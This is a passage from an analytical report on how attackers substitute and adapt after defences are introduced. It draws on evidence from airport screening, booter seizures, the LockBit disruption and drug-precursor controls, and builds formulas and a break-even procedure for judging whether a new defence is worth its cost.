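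The increase in security after September 2001 provided another test, of whether attacks would move between countries. In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, Enders and Sandler (2005) expected terrorists to turn from rich countries to poor ones, which could afford less protection. They found no general shift towards poor countries, though attacks that killed or injured Americans did shift towards low-income countries. Attacks also shifted from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially when the target was American. They concluded that homeland security had protected the United States, but not necessarily Americans abroad.

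The test by income might have missed a real shift for two reasons. Rich countries had few transnational attacks when the new security began, so there were few to displace. Countries such as Israel, Spain and Portugal had also moved into the rich group as their incomes grew, which added their attacks to that group's total. But there may have been no shift to find, because terrorists may have kept trying to attack rich countries. Enders and Sandler note that a well-guarded target can be worth the extra resources needed to attack it if terrorists value it highly enough, and that successful defences might even make it more prestigious.

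The regional shift is also weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. The data end in 2003, only nine quarters after the attacks, and the period includes the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The invasions gave terrorists new reasons to attack Americans in the Middle East and Asia, regardless of security at American airports.

The rate at which attackers substitute may vary even within one conflict. Clauset and colleagues (2010) found that Palestinian groups' choices depended on public support, competition with one another and the countermeasures they expected, and that these relationships often changed over time. A rate from the 1970s may therefore not apply to a different group, or to the same group ten years later.

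### Objections to the metal-detector evidence

Besides screening, hijackers faced several other changes in the early 1970s, any of which might have discouraged hijackings. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, shows that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, up from about 60 percent in 1972. Courts became much harsher, with sentences averaging almost 30 years in 1972 to 1974. No hijacker had died during an attempt before the third quarter of 1971, but 7 of the next 68 did.

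The Campbell review partly answers this objection. In Landes's figures, harsher punishment had no statistically discernible effect on hijackings. United Nations resolutions also had no such effect without metal detectors, according to the paper by Sandler and colleagues. Screening may explain part of the higher capture rate, because guards could arrest people at the checkpoint. If long sentences did drive some hijackers into kidnapping, that would still be substitution, but the analyst should attribute it to the whole set of measures, not to the metal detectors alone.

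The rise in other attacks is harder to explain. Israel began a series of military reprisals in September 1972, after terrorists killed Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics, and the Campbell review found that retaliation tends to increase terrorist attacks in the short run. A variable that switches on in January 1973 can't fully separate the effects of airport screening from those of anything else that began around then. Joint estimation helps track how one kind of attack relates to another, but it doesn't separate these effects either.

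The data are also sparse. Only 20 of the 84 quarters from 1968 to 1988 came before metal detectors, and many kinds of attack had few incidents in a typical quarter. Enders and Sandler warn in their 2005 paper that quarters with no attacks, or almost none, violate the assumptions behind ordinary significance tests. They used quarterly counts to reduce this problem and other statistical methods to handle the rest, but the estimates still depend on a small number of attacks.

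Another dispute concerns who the hijackers were. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) estimated how quickly one hijacking attempt followed another and whether each new measure lengthened the gap. Metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But when the researchers separated hijackers by motive, they found that the measures significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. Someone who hijacks a plane for ransom or to get to another country is unlikely to assassinate an ambassador instead. If most of the prevented hijackings were of this kind, then most of the extra assassinations and kidnappings must have had another cause.

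This objection applies more to Landes's figures, which cover all American hijackings, than to those of Enders and Sandler, who counted only transnational attacks with a political or social aim. Screening may also have reduced terrorist hijackings without producing a significant result, because there were too few of them. Still, if terrorist hijackings fell only slightly, terrorists had few to replace, and a large rise in other attacks is hard to explain by substitution.

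Because the data cover only transnational attacks, they can miss substitution or mistake other changes for it. If a group stops hijacking international flights and starts bombing targets at home, its new attacks are not counted and the defence looks more effective than it was. When a group that used to attack at home begins kidnapping foreigners, its attacks enter the data and look like a response to the defence. Changes in news coverage could also look like changes in terrorism, since the chronologies depend on what journalists report.

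### The size of the shift

Dividing the Campbell review's average rise in other attacks by its average fall in hijackings gives about 1.1 additional attacks for each hijacking prevented. Using the ends of the review's intervals, the ratio ranges from 0.4 (smallest rise, largest fall) to 3.1 (largest rise, smallest fall). This range only roughly indicates the uncertainty, because the review's figures are averages over overlapping categories and the studies share most of their data.

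For terrorists who would otherwise have hijacked planes, the substitution rate plausibly ranges from near zero, if the objection about motives is right, to slightly above one, though the data do not rule out higher values. The separate estimates agree on the direction and the methods have similar uses, so it is fairly likely that some terrorists switched to other forms of hostage-taking. Confidence in the one-for-one figure should be low because it rests largely on one chronology and one policy change. It is also well above the rate of about one half that Maheshri and Mastrobuoni measured for Italian bank guards with much better data.

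The embassy studies provide evidence of a shift from sieges towards assassinations, but not a usable ratio of substitution between them. The evidence that attacks move between countries is even weaker, because the result depends on whether the analyst groups countries by income or by region.

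## How long adaptation takes to appear

An evaluation that ends before attackers adapt will find no substitution, however much occurs later. Suppose burglars take seven months to find shops worth robbing after warehouses install alarms. A six-month study would record the full fall in warehouse burglaries and no rise at the shops. A twelve-month study would include five months of increased shop burglaries, but it would average them with the seven months before burglars moved.

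### How the retained share falls with time

The adaptation lag is the time between the start of a defence and the appearance of attackers' adaptation to it. Suppose a defence prevents E units of harm a month until attackers adapt after τ months, and then loses a fraction δ of that effect. Over a horizon of T months, it prevents E × τ units before the change and E × (1 − δ) × (T − τ) after it. A static estimate would be E × T, so

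Retained share = 1 − δ × (1 − τ/T)

If T is shorter than τ, the retained share is 1. Like the formula for the net effect, this is arithmetic and not a published result. It assumes the static estimate is right until attackers adapt.

Attackers rarely all adapt on the same day. If the loss grows quickly at first and then levels off towards δ, the formula becomes

Retained share = 1 − δ × [1 − (θ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/θ))]

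where θ is the time by which 63 percent of the eventual loss has appeared. The table compares the two versions for a defence that eventually loses 60 percent of its effect (δ = 0.6), with τ or θ set to six months.

| Length of evaluation | Retained share, sudden loss | Retained share, gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 87% |
| 6 months | 100% | 78% |
| 1 year | 70% | 66% |
| 2 years | 55% | 55% |
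| 5 years | 46% | 46% |

The versions give similar results over two years or more, so an analyst with a rough idea of the average delay doesn't need to know exactly how the loss builds up. Gradual adaptation produces a 13 percent loss in the first three months, but few evaluations could distinguish that from chance.

These figures are averages over the whole period. Over five years, the defence delivers an average of 46 percent of its estimated benefit, but by the end of that period it delivers only 40 percent. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for the defence needs the 40 percent figure.

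If attackers recover completely (δ = 1), the retained share is τ/T. The total benefit is then fixed at τ months of the defence's original effect, however long the horizon. If δ is greater than 1, the defence increases risk once attackers adapt, which cancels the early benefit by T = δτ/(δ − 1). With δ at 1.5 and a lag of six months, the net benefit reaches zero at 18 months, but a one-year evaluation would still show a quarter of the static estimate.

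### Seizing websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Each attack typically lasts five to ten minutes, and several organisations count them, so researchers can measure recovery much more precisely than they can for burglary.

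On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first seizure. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured what happened to the sellers, their customers and the number of attacks.

Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 returned, most at an address that closely resembled the old one. The median delay among those 25 was 19 hours, so about a quarter of all the booters seized in that wave were back within 19 hours. The other 23 never came back, and the operators of two of them advertised their code for sale or looked for freelance work. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

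The perfect return rate in the second wave may reflect which operators it hit, and not necessarily an increase in boldness. Most of those 11 had already shown that a seizure would not make them quit, whereas the first wave also hit people who were easier to discourage. Operators did become faster at getting a site working after registering a new address, with the median time falling from eight hours to two.

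Customers followed at a much lower rate. Before the first wave, the seized addresses received about 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. The replacement sites settled at around 5,000 after two weeks, and Vu and colleagues put the loss of traffic at 80 to 90 percent. The second wave cut traffic to the replacement sites by a further 70 percent, but traffic recovered within two weeks, perhaps because the remaining customers were more committed.

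Attacks fell after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20 to 40 percent, using four sources. Two are networks of honeypots, decoy servers that look useful to attackers and record attempts to exploit them. The third is customer alerts from NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the fourth is the running totals that booters publish to attract business. The table converts the regression coefficients for each source into percentages. The NETSCOUT figures cover only attacks that use UDP, an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit.

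| Source | Attacks a week, before and after | Change after allowing for trend and season (95% interval) | Change at Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62 to −3) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63 to −13) | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26 to −4) | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20 to −5) | −9%, not significant |

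The last column casts serious doubt on the headline figure, because in two of the four sources attacks fell about as much the previous Christmas, when police had seized nothing. Vu and colleagues think the takedown did contribute, since only the 2022 fall appears in all four sources, but they treat the measured fall as an upper bound on its effect. They also tried different start and end dates for the effect and kept those that fitted well, so the six-week duration is approximate and the tests probably overstate the effect's statistical significance. NETSCOUT's count of attacks using TCP, another internet protocol, showed no significant change. The second wave had no significant effect in any source.

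An evaluator could reach three different conclusions from this operation. Someone who only checked whether the sites were back online would say it had failed within days. Someone who tracked visits to the seized booters and their replacements would report a lasting success. Attack counts come closest to measuring the net effect, and they imply a modest benefit that soon disappeared. Even if attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent for the full six weeks, the operation prevented only 2 to 5 percent of a year's attacks.

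The measures differ because customers could switch sellers. Two large booters that accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new small ones opened. Vu and colleagues could not follow individual customers from the old services to the new ones, but some customers evidently knew of alternatives, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter's site also visited another booter's site.

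Attack volumes took about six weeks to recover after police seized 15 booter addresses in December 2018. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar timescale in a study by Edwards and colleagues of botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In that study, most botnet takedowns had little remaining effect on spam after six weeks, though the effects lasted longer when the takedowns included seizures. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since spam and denial-of-service attacks are different trades.

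Ife and colleagues followed three malware networks for a year, including the period after police and security companies tried to take them down in late 2015. They saw operators move their activity or carry on despite the takedown attempts. But their data covered only one day a week, which is too infrequent to measure a lag of hours. A network could have disappeared for two days without the data showing any interruption.

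### An advertising campaign that worked while it ran

The UK's National Crime Agency tried to discourage booters' customers instead of closing the sites. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for denial-of-service attacks that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. According to Vu and colleagues, who summarise an earlier evaluation, attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared shortly after the adverts stopped.

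Attackers may not have adapted to the adverts at all. Teenagers keep discovering booters, and those who began searching in July 2018 never saw a warning. If that explains the rebound, the agency could have kept the benefit by continuing to pay for adverts. By contrast, a second wave of seizures five months after the first had no measurable effect, though it was also much smaller. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term effects, so the British result may not transfer well.

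### Ransomware after LockBit

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. LockBit's operators leased their ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. According to Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on* (2025), the group accounted for 25 percent of the victims listed on ransomware leak sites in 2023, about twice the share of its nearest rival.

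Police from several countries seized LockBit's infrastructure on 20 February 2024 in Operation Cronos. Vu and colleagues note that the group resurfaced a week later. Police struck again on 7 May. *Inside LockBit* (2025) reports that the group stayed active through 2024 but with almost 80 percent less revenue, a figure from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. A year after the second strike, someone leaked a database from the panel that affiliates use. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, which analyses the leak, identifies the database as LockBit 4.0's, so the operators had released another version by then.

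Affiliates, however, could lease from someone else. S-RM (2025), a security consultancy, reports that ransomware attacks kept rising while Akira, PLAY and RansomHub quickly took over LockBit's share. If LockBit's share of victims had fallen as much as its revenue and nobody had replaced it, the total number of victims would have dropped by about a fifth. This evidence is weaker than the counts of denial-of-service attacks, because nobody knows how fast ransomware would have grown without the operation. Still, the pattern resembles what happened to the booters, in that the supplier returned within days but never won back most of its business, and its competitors picked up much of the demand.

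### Controls on chemicals for making drugs

Replacing a chemical takes longer than replacing a web address. In mid-1995 the American government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals from which producers make methamphetamine, partly by closing a company that was diverting them. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the results:

| Measure | Initial change | Recovery |
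|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

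Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 percent. Hospital and treatment admissions are the best guide to how quickly use recovered. There was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so an evaluator measuring only burglary would have found little benefit even in the first month.

After four months the price was back to normal, but buyers were still getting a weaker drug and fewer of them were ending up in hospital, so price alone would have overstated the market's recovery. If admissions returned to normal in a straight line over 18 months, the total benefit was the same as a 50 percent fall lasting nine months. Over five years, that is 9/60, or 15 percent, of the benefit if the 50 percent fall had lasted the whole time.

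The effects of other controls lasted longer. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of them effective. Methamphetamine purity took three years to begin recovering after a 1989 federal law. Hospital admissions began to rise again six months after a 1995 law and a year after a 1997 law, although after the 1997 law they were still below their earlier level eight years later.

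The longest-lasting result concerns cocaine. Producers need an oxidising agent, and the 1989 law restricted the usual one, potassium permanganate. American production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, surged in the early 2000s, and regulators restricted that too in 2006. Past-year cocaine use then fell by 32 percent, and the separate studies of seizures, hospital stays and use found little or no recovery over the next five to eight years. Blocking the substitute may explain why the decline lasted, though there could be other causes too.

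Separate studies credit the 1995 law with a 48 percent fall in Californian hospital admissions and the company closure with a 50 percent fall. These are presumably the same fall, yet the review counts both interventions as effective. Giommoni and colleagues also saw a high risk that unrelated changes had affected the results of seven of the studies.

The lag may have been too short to see where producers elsewhere were already supplying the market. Between 2004 and 2006, American states restricted sales of cold medicines that people used to make methamphetamine in small laboratories. Police seizures of laboratories fell by 36 percent, but one study found no change in methamphetamine prices, consumption or arrests. Another, by Freylejer and Orr, estimated that the market share of imports from Mexico rose from about 60 percent to 75–85 percent near the border, and from 40 percent to 60–75 percent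 in the areas farthest away. The extra imports cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the price rise that the restrictions would otherwise have caused.

The newest case, fentanyl, is too recent for anyone to measure a full recovery. Small Wars Journal describes research that found a fentanyl shortage in some areas, and much lower purity, after China cracked down on the trafficking of precursors to Mexico. The purity data run from 2023 to 2025. Methamphetamine purity took up to 18 months to recover in the 1990s, and longer after some other controls, so a fall in fentanyl purity lasting a year or two would not show that the market had changed permanently.

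### Terrorist attack cycles

Terrorist attacks rise and fall in cycles, and Enders and Sandler report that the cycles are longer for operations that are harder to organise. They think this is because the authorities respond to a wave of attacks, the terrorists work out how to adapt, and both steps take longer for a hijacking than for a simple bombing. For attacks that kill or injure anyone, the cycle lasts just under two years.

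A cycle includes the time the authorities take to respond as well as the attackers' adaptation lag. It still sets a minimum length for a useful evaluation, because a defence that begins at the peak of a two-year cycle will seem to work for the next year even if it does nothing.

The estimated lag between the introduction of airport metal detectors and the rise in deadly attacks depends heavily on the statistical method. Enders and Sandler fitted two models to the number of transnational attacks with at least one death. The first allows a sudden shift when American airports began screening in early 1973, and nearly all of the increase, about 8 more attacks per quarter, appears at the start. The second lets the level drift over time, and attacks rise steadily until the third quarter of 1976, from 8 per quarter to 22.

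If metal detectors caused the whole rise, terrorists took between a few months and three and a half years to adapt. Other changes in those years make it doubtful that detectors were the only cause. Enders and Sandler suggest that the time varied partly because airports outside the United States installed detectors more gradually. A slow rise may therefore reflect the gradual spread of detectors as well as the time terrorists needed to learn new methods.

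Short evaluations can also make a policy look worse than it is. According to Enders and Sandler, terrorists respond to a military reprisal by bringing forward attacks they had planned for later. An evaluation that stopped after three months would include the extra attacks but miss the quieter period that followed. Enders and Sandler found that the increase in attacks after the American raid on Libya in 1986 faded quickly.

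### What determines the lag

An attacker has to notice the defence, find an alternative and get it working. The adaptation lag is roughly the total time these three steps take, and the slowest step usually matters most.

When police seize a booter, its operator notices at once because the site has gone, and customers see a police notice when they try to log in. Automated attackers can take much longer to notice. One user, probably a reseller, kept sending about 500 attack requests a day to a seized booter in the spring of 2023, months after the first wave. Attackers could therefore take longer to respond to a defence that makes attacks fail silently, for example by accepting an order and never carrying it out, than to one that displays a warning.

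Attackers find an alternative quickly when one already exists. Ransomware affiliates had rival suppliers to approach, and American methamphetamine dealers already bought from Mexico. The rest of the delay depends on the alternative's setup cost and the skill it requires. Some booter operators kept spare web addresses, whereas a drug producer who loses a bulk supplier has to find another source of the chemical or learn a different recipe.

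The table gives the measured lags from shortest to longest. The explanations in the last column are inferences from individual cases, since no study has varied these factors separately.

| Time scale | Adaptation | Measured lag | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | A seized booter reopens at a new address | Median of 19 hours in the first wave, 42 in the second | Very low setup cost; no new skill; the operator notices at once |
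| Days | LockBit's operators resume business | About a week | The operators remain free and keep their skills, but must rebuild servers |
| Weeks | Denial-of-service attacks return to their earlier level | About six weeks | Surviving sellers are ready alternatives; customers need little skill but must find them |
| Months | Methamphetamine producers replace a lost source of precursors | 4 months for price, up to 18 for purity and hospital admissions | Few bulk suppliers; a new source takes time to arrange |
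| Months to years | Terrorists turn from hijacking to other deadly attacks | From almost none to three and a half years, depending on the model | Planning and training; the defence spreads gradually between countries |
| Years | Methamphetamine producers recover from the 1989 precursor law | Purity begins to rise after three years | The law covers the whole country, so producers need new sources or recipes |
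| None seen in 5 to 8 years | Cocaine producers replace sodium permanganate | No clear recovery by the end of the studies | Regulators had already restricted the closest alternative |

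## Choosing a substitution rate for a new defence

Nobody can observe how attackers respond to a defence that does not exist yet, so an analyst has to borrow a substitution rate from defences that have already been studied. The table below lists the main cases. Two are defences that covered only part of a country: a car tracker in Mexico (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*) and the first phase of a border barrier in Israel (Getmansky, Grossman and Wright, 2019, *Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers*). The evidence ratings are judgements.

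| Field | Defence | What attackers switched to | Size of substitution | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street crime | Focused policing, mostly American | Nearby streets | Zero or slightly below, in crimes per crime prevented | Rarely tracked | Fair: 16 studies, most with one control area |
| Car theft | Advertised trackers, Mexico | The same models in other states | 0.18 thefts per theft prevented | Not measured | Fair: one programme, insured cars only |
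| Bank robbery | Guards, Italy | Unguarded banks nearby | Over 0.5 robberies per robbery prevented | Not measured | Good: every robbery in a decade |
| Terrorism | Airport screening | Kidnappings and other attacks | About 1.1 attacks per hijacking prevented (0.4 to 3.1) | Almost none to 3.5 years | Weak: mostly one chronology |
| Street crime | Patrols and city services, Bogotá | Nearby streets | About 9 crimes per crime prevented, but consistent with 0 | Within 8 months | Weak on size |
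| Vehicle smuggling | Border barrier, Israel | Towns not yet protected | A rise similar to the fall | Not measured | Fair: one barrier |
| Methamphetamine | Limits on cold medicines | Imports from Mexico | 62 to 83% of the price rise cancelled | Too short to see | Fair: one study |
| Methamphetamine | Closure of a precursor supplier | Other sources or recipes | Nearly full recovery of hospital admissions | Up to 18 months | Good |
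| Cocaine | Limits on a substitute chemical | Nothing seen | Little or no recovery | None in 5 to 8 years | Fair |
| Denial-of-service attacks | Seizure of 48 booters | Reopened and rival sellers | Full recovery from a fall of at most 20 to 40% | About 6 weeks | Fair: Christmas may explain part of the fall |
| Ransomware | Disruption of LockBit | Rival suppliers | No ratio; total attacks kept rising | Not measured for affiliates | Weak |
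| Terrorism | Stronger embassies | Assassinations | No usable ratio | Not measured | Weak |
| Car theft | Hidden trackers, United States | Nothing seen | Thefts fell for owners with and without trackers | Not measured | Fair |
| Various crimes | Situational prevention | New targets, methods, times or offences | Found in 22 to 36% of tests, which is not a rate | Rarely tracked | Fair on frequency, none on size |

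The first five rows give the number of events elsewhere for each event prevented at the protected point, so an analyst can compare them. The other rows use units that don't convert into that ratio or into each other. For example, imports that cancelled 62 percent of a price rise do not amount to 0.62 drug sales for each sale prevented.

Even the comparable ratios are not values of d. The displaced fraction is the share of all attempts that move, so

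d = share of attempts that leave × share of those leaving that reappear elsewhere

Guards at Italian banks cut robberies by 35 to 40 percent, and a little over half of the missing robberies reappeared at other banks. Multiplying the two figures gives a d of only about 0.2. The Mexican tracker cut thefts by 48 percent, and 18 percent of those reappeared, so d was about 0.09. Both calculations assume that the missing crimes were never attempted and that displaced offenders succeeded as often as before. On the Italian evidence, a d of 0.5 would be justified only if the new defence deterred nearly all attackers.

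### Errors in the measured rates

Several common errors hide substitution, and using too small a buffer area is probably the easiest to make. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear rise in thefts of other car models inside the four Mexican states with trackers. The extra thefts were of the same Ford models in other states, so an evaluator who looked only inside the four states would have reported a substitution rate of zero. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests trying buffer areas of more than one size. A figure from a study with a single small buffer should be the bottom of the range, and the top should come from a study that looked farther away.

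Studies with short follow-up need a different correction. The analyst can use the study's substitution rate for the period it covered and a higher rate afterwards, timing the increase by the lag observed in the most similar case.

Unmeasured methods are harder to allow for. Few of the tests in Guerette and Bowers's review looked for a change of target, method or time. CREST considers this gap especially important for terrorism, where the choice of target and tactics matters greatly. Widening the range for nearby places will not account for an unmeasured method, because a new method may do a different amount of harm. It is better to enter each unmeasured method as a separate alternative with its own wide range.

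Evaluators may also be slower to publish disappointing results. Bowers and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how many studies were missing and what those studies would have found. Using the most favourable results, they estimated that three were missing, and correcting for these cut the estimated benefit in surrounding areas from 15 to 10 percent, measured as a ratio of crime counts. Using the least favourable results, they estimated that none were missing. This correction is small compared with the others.

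Substitution can look larger than it was when other kinds of attack rise for reasons unrelated to the defence. Online fraud grows with online shopping, and kidnappings in the 1970s may have risen partly because of Israeli reprisals. The bottom of the range should be the substitution that remains after the analyst removes the largest plausible trend. For airport screening, that remainder could be close to zero. A falling trend can hide real substitution.

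Contaminated control areas can bias the rate in either direction. In the worked example of the displacement quotient, 20 displaced crimes in the control area cut the measured ratio from 0.3 to 0.19. If the scheme had deterred 20 crimes there, the ratio would have risen to 0.42, because the buffer would have looked worse by comparison. Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this problem by comparing each group of cars with its own earlier trend rather than with cars in other states. His estimate is valid only if nothing else changed theft risk at the same time.

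For street crime, most of these corrections raise the top of the range above one half. For airport screening, they mainly lower the bottom of the range, because the main uncertainty is whether the metal detectors caused the other attacks at all.

### What predicts substitution

Criminologists have a list, mostly based on theory, of conditions under which they expect offenders to move elsewhere. The cases in the table allow a rough test of that list.

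Of the factors that might predict substitution, the availability of close alternatives has the best support. The contrast between Italian and Australian bank robbers is consistent with it, as is the lasting fall in cocaine use after regulators restricted the nearest substitute chemical. A close alternative need not be nearby, as the Mexican case shows. Thieves there did not clearly turn to other cars in the same state, and Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that many of them were meeting demand for particular models, as happens in the market for stolen parts. A thief with a buyer for Ford Windstar doors needs a Windstar. Almost any car would be a close alternative for a kidnapper, who only needs a vehicle.

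Partial coverage fits the Italian and Mexican cases, and the Israeli one even better. Getmansky and colleagues found a large fall in the smuggling of stolen vehicles in protected towns and a similar rise in unprotected ones. But partial coverage is not enough to cause displacement. When police add patrols on one street, crime usually doesn't rise on the next. Guerette reports that evaluators of a British community development programme found signs of displacement in 2 percent of the 383 surrounding zones they examined, and signs of diffusion in 23 percent. Bowers and colleagues also didn't find more displacement around smaller treated areas, though only three of their studies covered small ones.

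Lojack, the hidden transmitter, provides something close to a natural comparison for the effect of visibility, because it had opposite effects on other car owners in two countries. American thieves could not tell which cars had it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by Ayres and Levitt, reports a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives falls of 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are total changes since the device arrived, so other causes may have contributed.

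In Mexico, Ford fitted the device to selected new models in four states, and its distributors advertised this in the local media, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. The contrast supports the predictions that a visible defence displaces attackers and that uncertainty about what is protected deters them. But the two countries compared have different markets for stolen cars, so visibility may not account for the whole difference.

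Commitment predicts that attackers will not give up, but not necessarily that they will go elsewhere. Dugan and colleagues found that airport measures significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings, which suggests that some terrorists kept trying to hijack planes. Cocaine traffickers at Rotterdam also stayed, and used port employees to get past the new checks. The apparent rise in property crime in Bogotá fits too, but chance could explain it. An analyst can lower q fairly confidently when attackers are committed, but how many of them move, and how many stay and try to defeat the defence, depends on the alternatives.

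Opportunistic attackers should give up rather than substitute, as German motorcycle thieves and many of the women at London's prostitution market did. Several of the standard examples, however, are thought experiments rather than measurements. Guerette argues, surely correctly, that guests who pocket hotel coat hangers won't go looking for hotels that fail to secure them, and that commuters won't choose a less convenient road so that they can speed.

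Expensive or difficult alternatives seem to delay substitution more than they reduce its final rate. Methamphetamine producers took up to 18 months to recover from the loss of a supplier, but they did recover. An analyst should therefore treat such obstacles as evidence of a long lag, unless they outweigh what the crime is worth to the attacker.

The prediction about transferable skills rests mostly on theory. Ransomware affiliates took their skills to other suppliers, but no study compared them with criminals whose skills were useless elsewhere. One case is consistent with the prediction. According to Guerette, after police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, observers saw none of its dealers at the heroin market where some people claimed they had moved. The dealers may have lacked the contacts to sell heroin, or the heroin dealers may have kept them out.

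CREST's review suggests that attackers' expectations about how long the defence will last also help predict substitution. Offenders typically moved their crimes to another time when they thought extra patrols were temporary, because they would lose little by waiting for the patrols to end.

These features overlap too much for an analyst to score each one and add up the scores. A bank guard is visible, covers only one bank and leaves close alternatives, and nobody knows how much each contributes to the substitution rate of one half. The features are more useful for deciding which past cases resemble the new one.

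### From reference cases to a decision

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List what attackers could do instead, including giving up and any options that nobody has measured.
2. Choose at least two past cases that resemble the new defence, preferably with different results.
3. Ask people who know the attackers for a range for d and for the harm at each alternative.
4. Run the model with d at 0 and with d at 1.
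5. Find the break-even d, the value at which the decision changes, and report it next to the range.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential* has a checklist that helps with the list of alternatives. Its questions cover whether offenders depend on the crime for a living, can travel, and have or could acquire the skills for other crimes with similar rewards. They also cover whether offenders could get the same rewards legally, whether nearby targets are protected, and whether other criminals control the new location. Patrol officers, probation officers, shopkeepers and residents may each know some of the answers.

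When choosing reference cases, similar features matter more than a shared field. If one of several competing banks installs a better fraud filter, a fraudster can try the next bank. Guards at Italian banks may therefore be a closer match than a national switch to chip cards, even though the chip cards also concern fraud.

For the third step, it probably helps to ask about people before asking about fractions. An analyst might ask an expert how many of 100 burglars who would have attacked these warehouses would burgle something else within a year, and what they would burgle. Asking immediately afterwards how much harm those same burglars would do keeps the estimate of d linked to the estimate of harm at the alternative target. That link could easily be lost if two experts each gave a range for one of the estimates.

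The warehouse alarms can illustrate the last two steps, with the same 100 attempts a year and the same success rates as before. Suppose the alarms cost the equivalent of 30 units of harm a year. Setting q to 0 is cautious, because a burglar who gives up does no harm anywhere. The net-effect formula then gives

Break-even d = (static estimate − cost) ÷ [N × (pB × hB − pA′ × hA)]

This applies when an attempt on a shop does more harm than one on a protected warehouse. If there are several alternatives, pB × hB should be the average over the ones that displaced burglars choose.

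| Harm per shop burglary (hB) | Net effect at d = 0 | Net effect at d = 1 | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 42.5 | None: always worth the cost |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40 | −10 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 40 | −40 | 0.125 |

Suppose the analyst chooses the Mexican tracker and the Italian guards as reference cases, and expects the alarms to drive away at least half of the burglars. If between 18 and 50 percent of the burglars driven away reappear at shops, d lies between 0.09 and 0.5. When a shop burglary does as much harm as a warehouse burglary, the break-even is at the top of that range, so the alarms are probably worth buying. When it does twice as much harm, the break-even of 0.2 is well inside the range, so the decision depends on how much substitution occurs.

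The analyst can also use the comparison to decide whether to keep researching d. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value to a decision-maker if it cannot change the decision. A better estimate of d would be useless for this purchase if shop burglaries do only a quarter as much harm, but it could be worth paying for if they do twice as much.

The d in this formula is an average over the period of the decision, so it depends on the lag as well as the final value. If the final value is 0.8 but burglars take six months to move, d averages 0.4 over the first year and 0.72 over five years. If the burglaries are equally harmful, the alarms are worth renting for one year but not for five.

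The analyst can report that the alarms are worth their cost unless more than half of the warehouse burglars turn to shops. A police officer who knows the local burglars can dispute that claim more easily than a retained share of 82.5 percent, though both come from the same model.

### The objection to borrowing rates

Critics can reasonably object that a substitution rate from one field is weak evidence about another. The displaced fraction depends on the particular attackers, their alternatives and the defence they face, so there is no reason to expect it to be constant. Clauset and colleagues' work on Palestinian groups suggests that a rate may not hold even throughout one conflict, so applying a rate from Italian bank robbers to card fraud seems even harder to justify.

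Borrowing ideas across fields is easier to justify than borrowing numbers. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, argue that computer security researchers should use theories about how a criminal's immediate surroundings create opportunities. They compare passwords and firewalls to fences and locks, and regularly updated software to well-kept buildings. They also propose a new definition of "place" for online crime, based on location, state and function. The definition of place matters for any borrowed substitution rate because the Bogotá researchers looked for displacement within 250 metres, while a booter's customer can reach every rival seller without travelling.

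A static estimate also uses a substitution rate. It sets d to 0, and usually nobody has checked that figure against attackers in any field. An analyst who leaves substitution out because the evidence is poor is still making a fairly extreme assumption about it.

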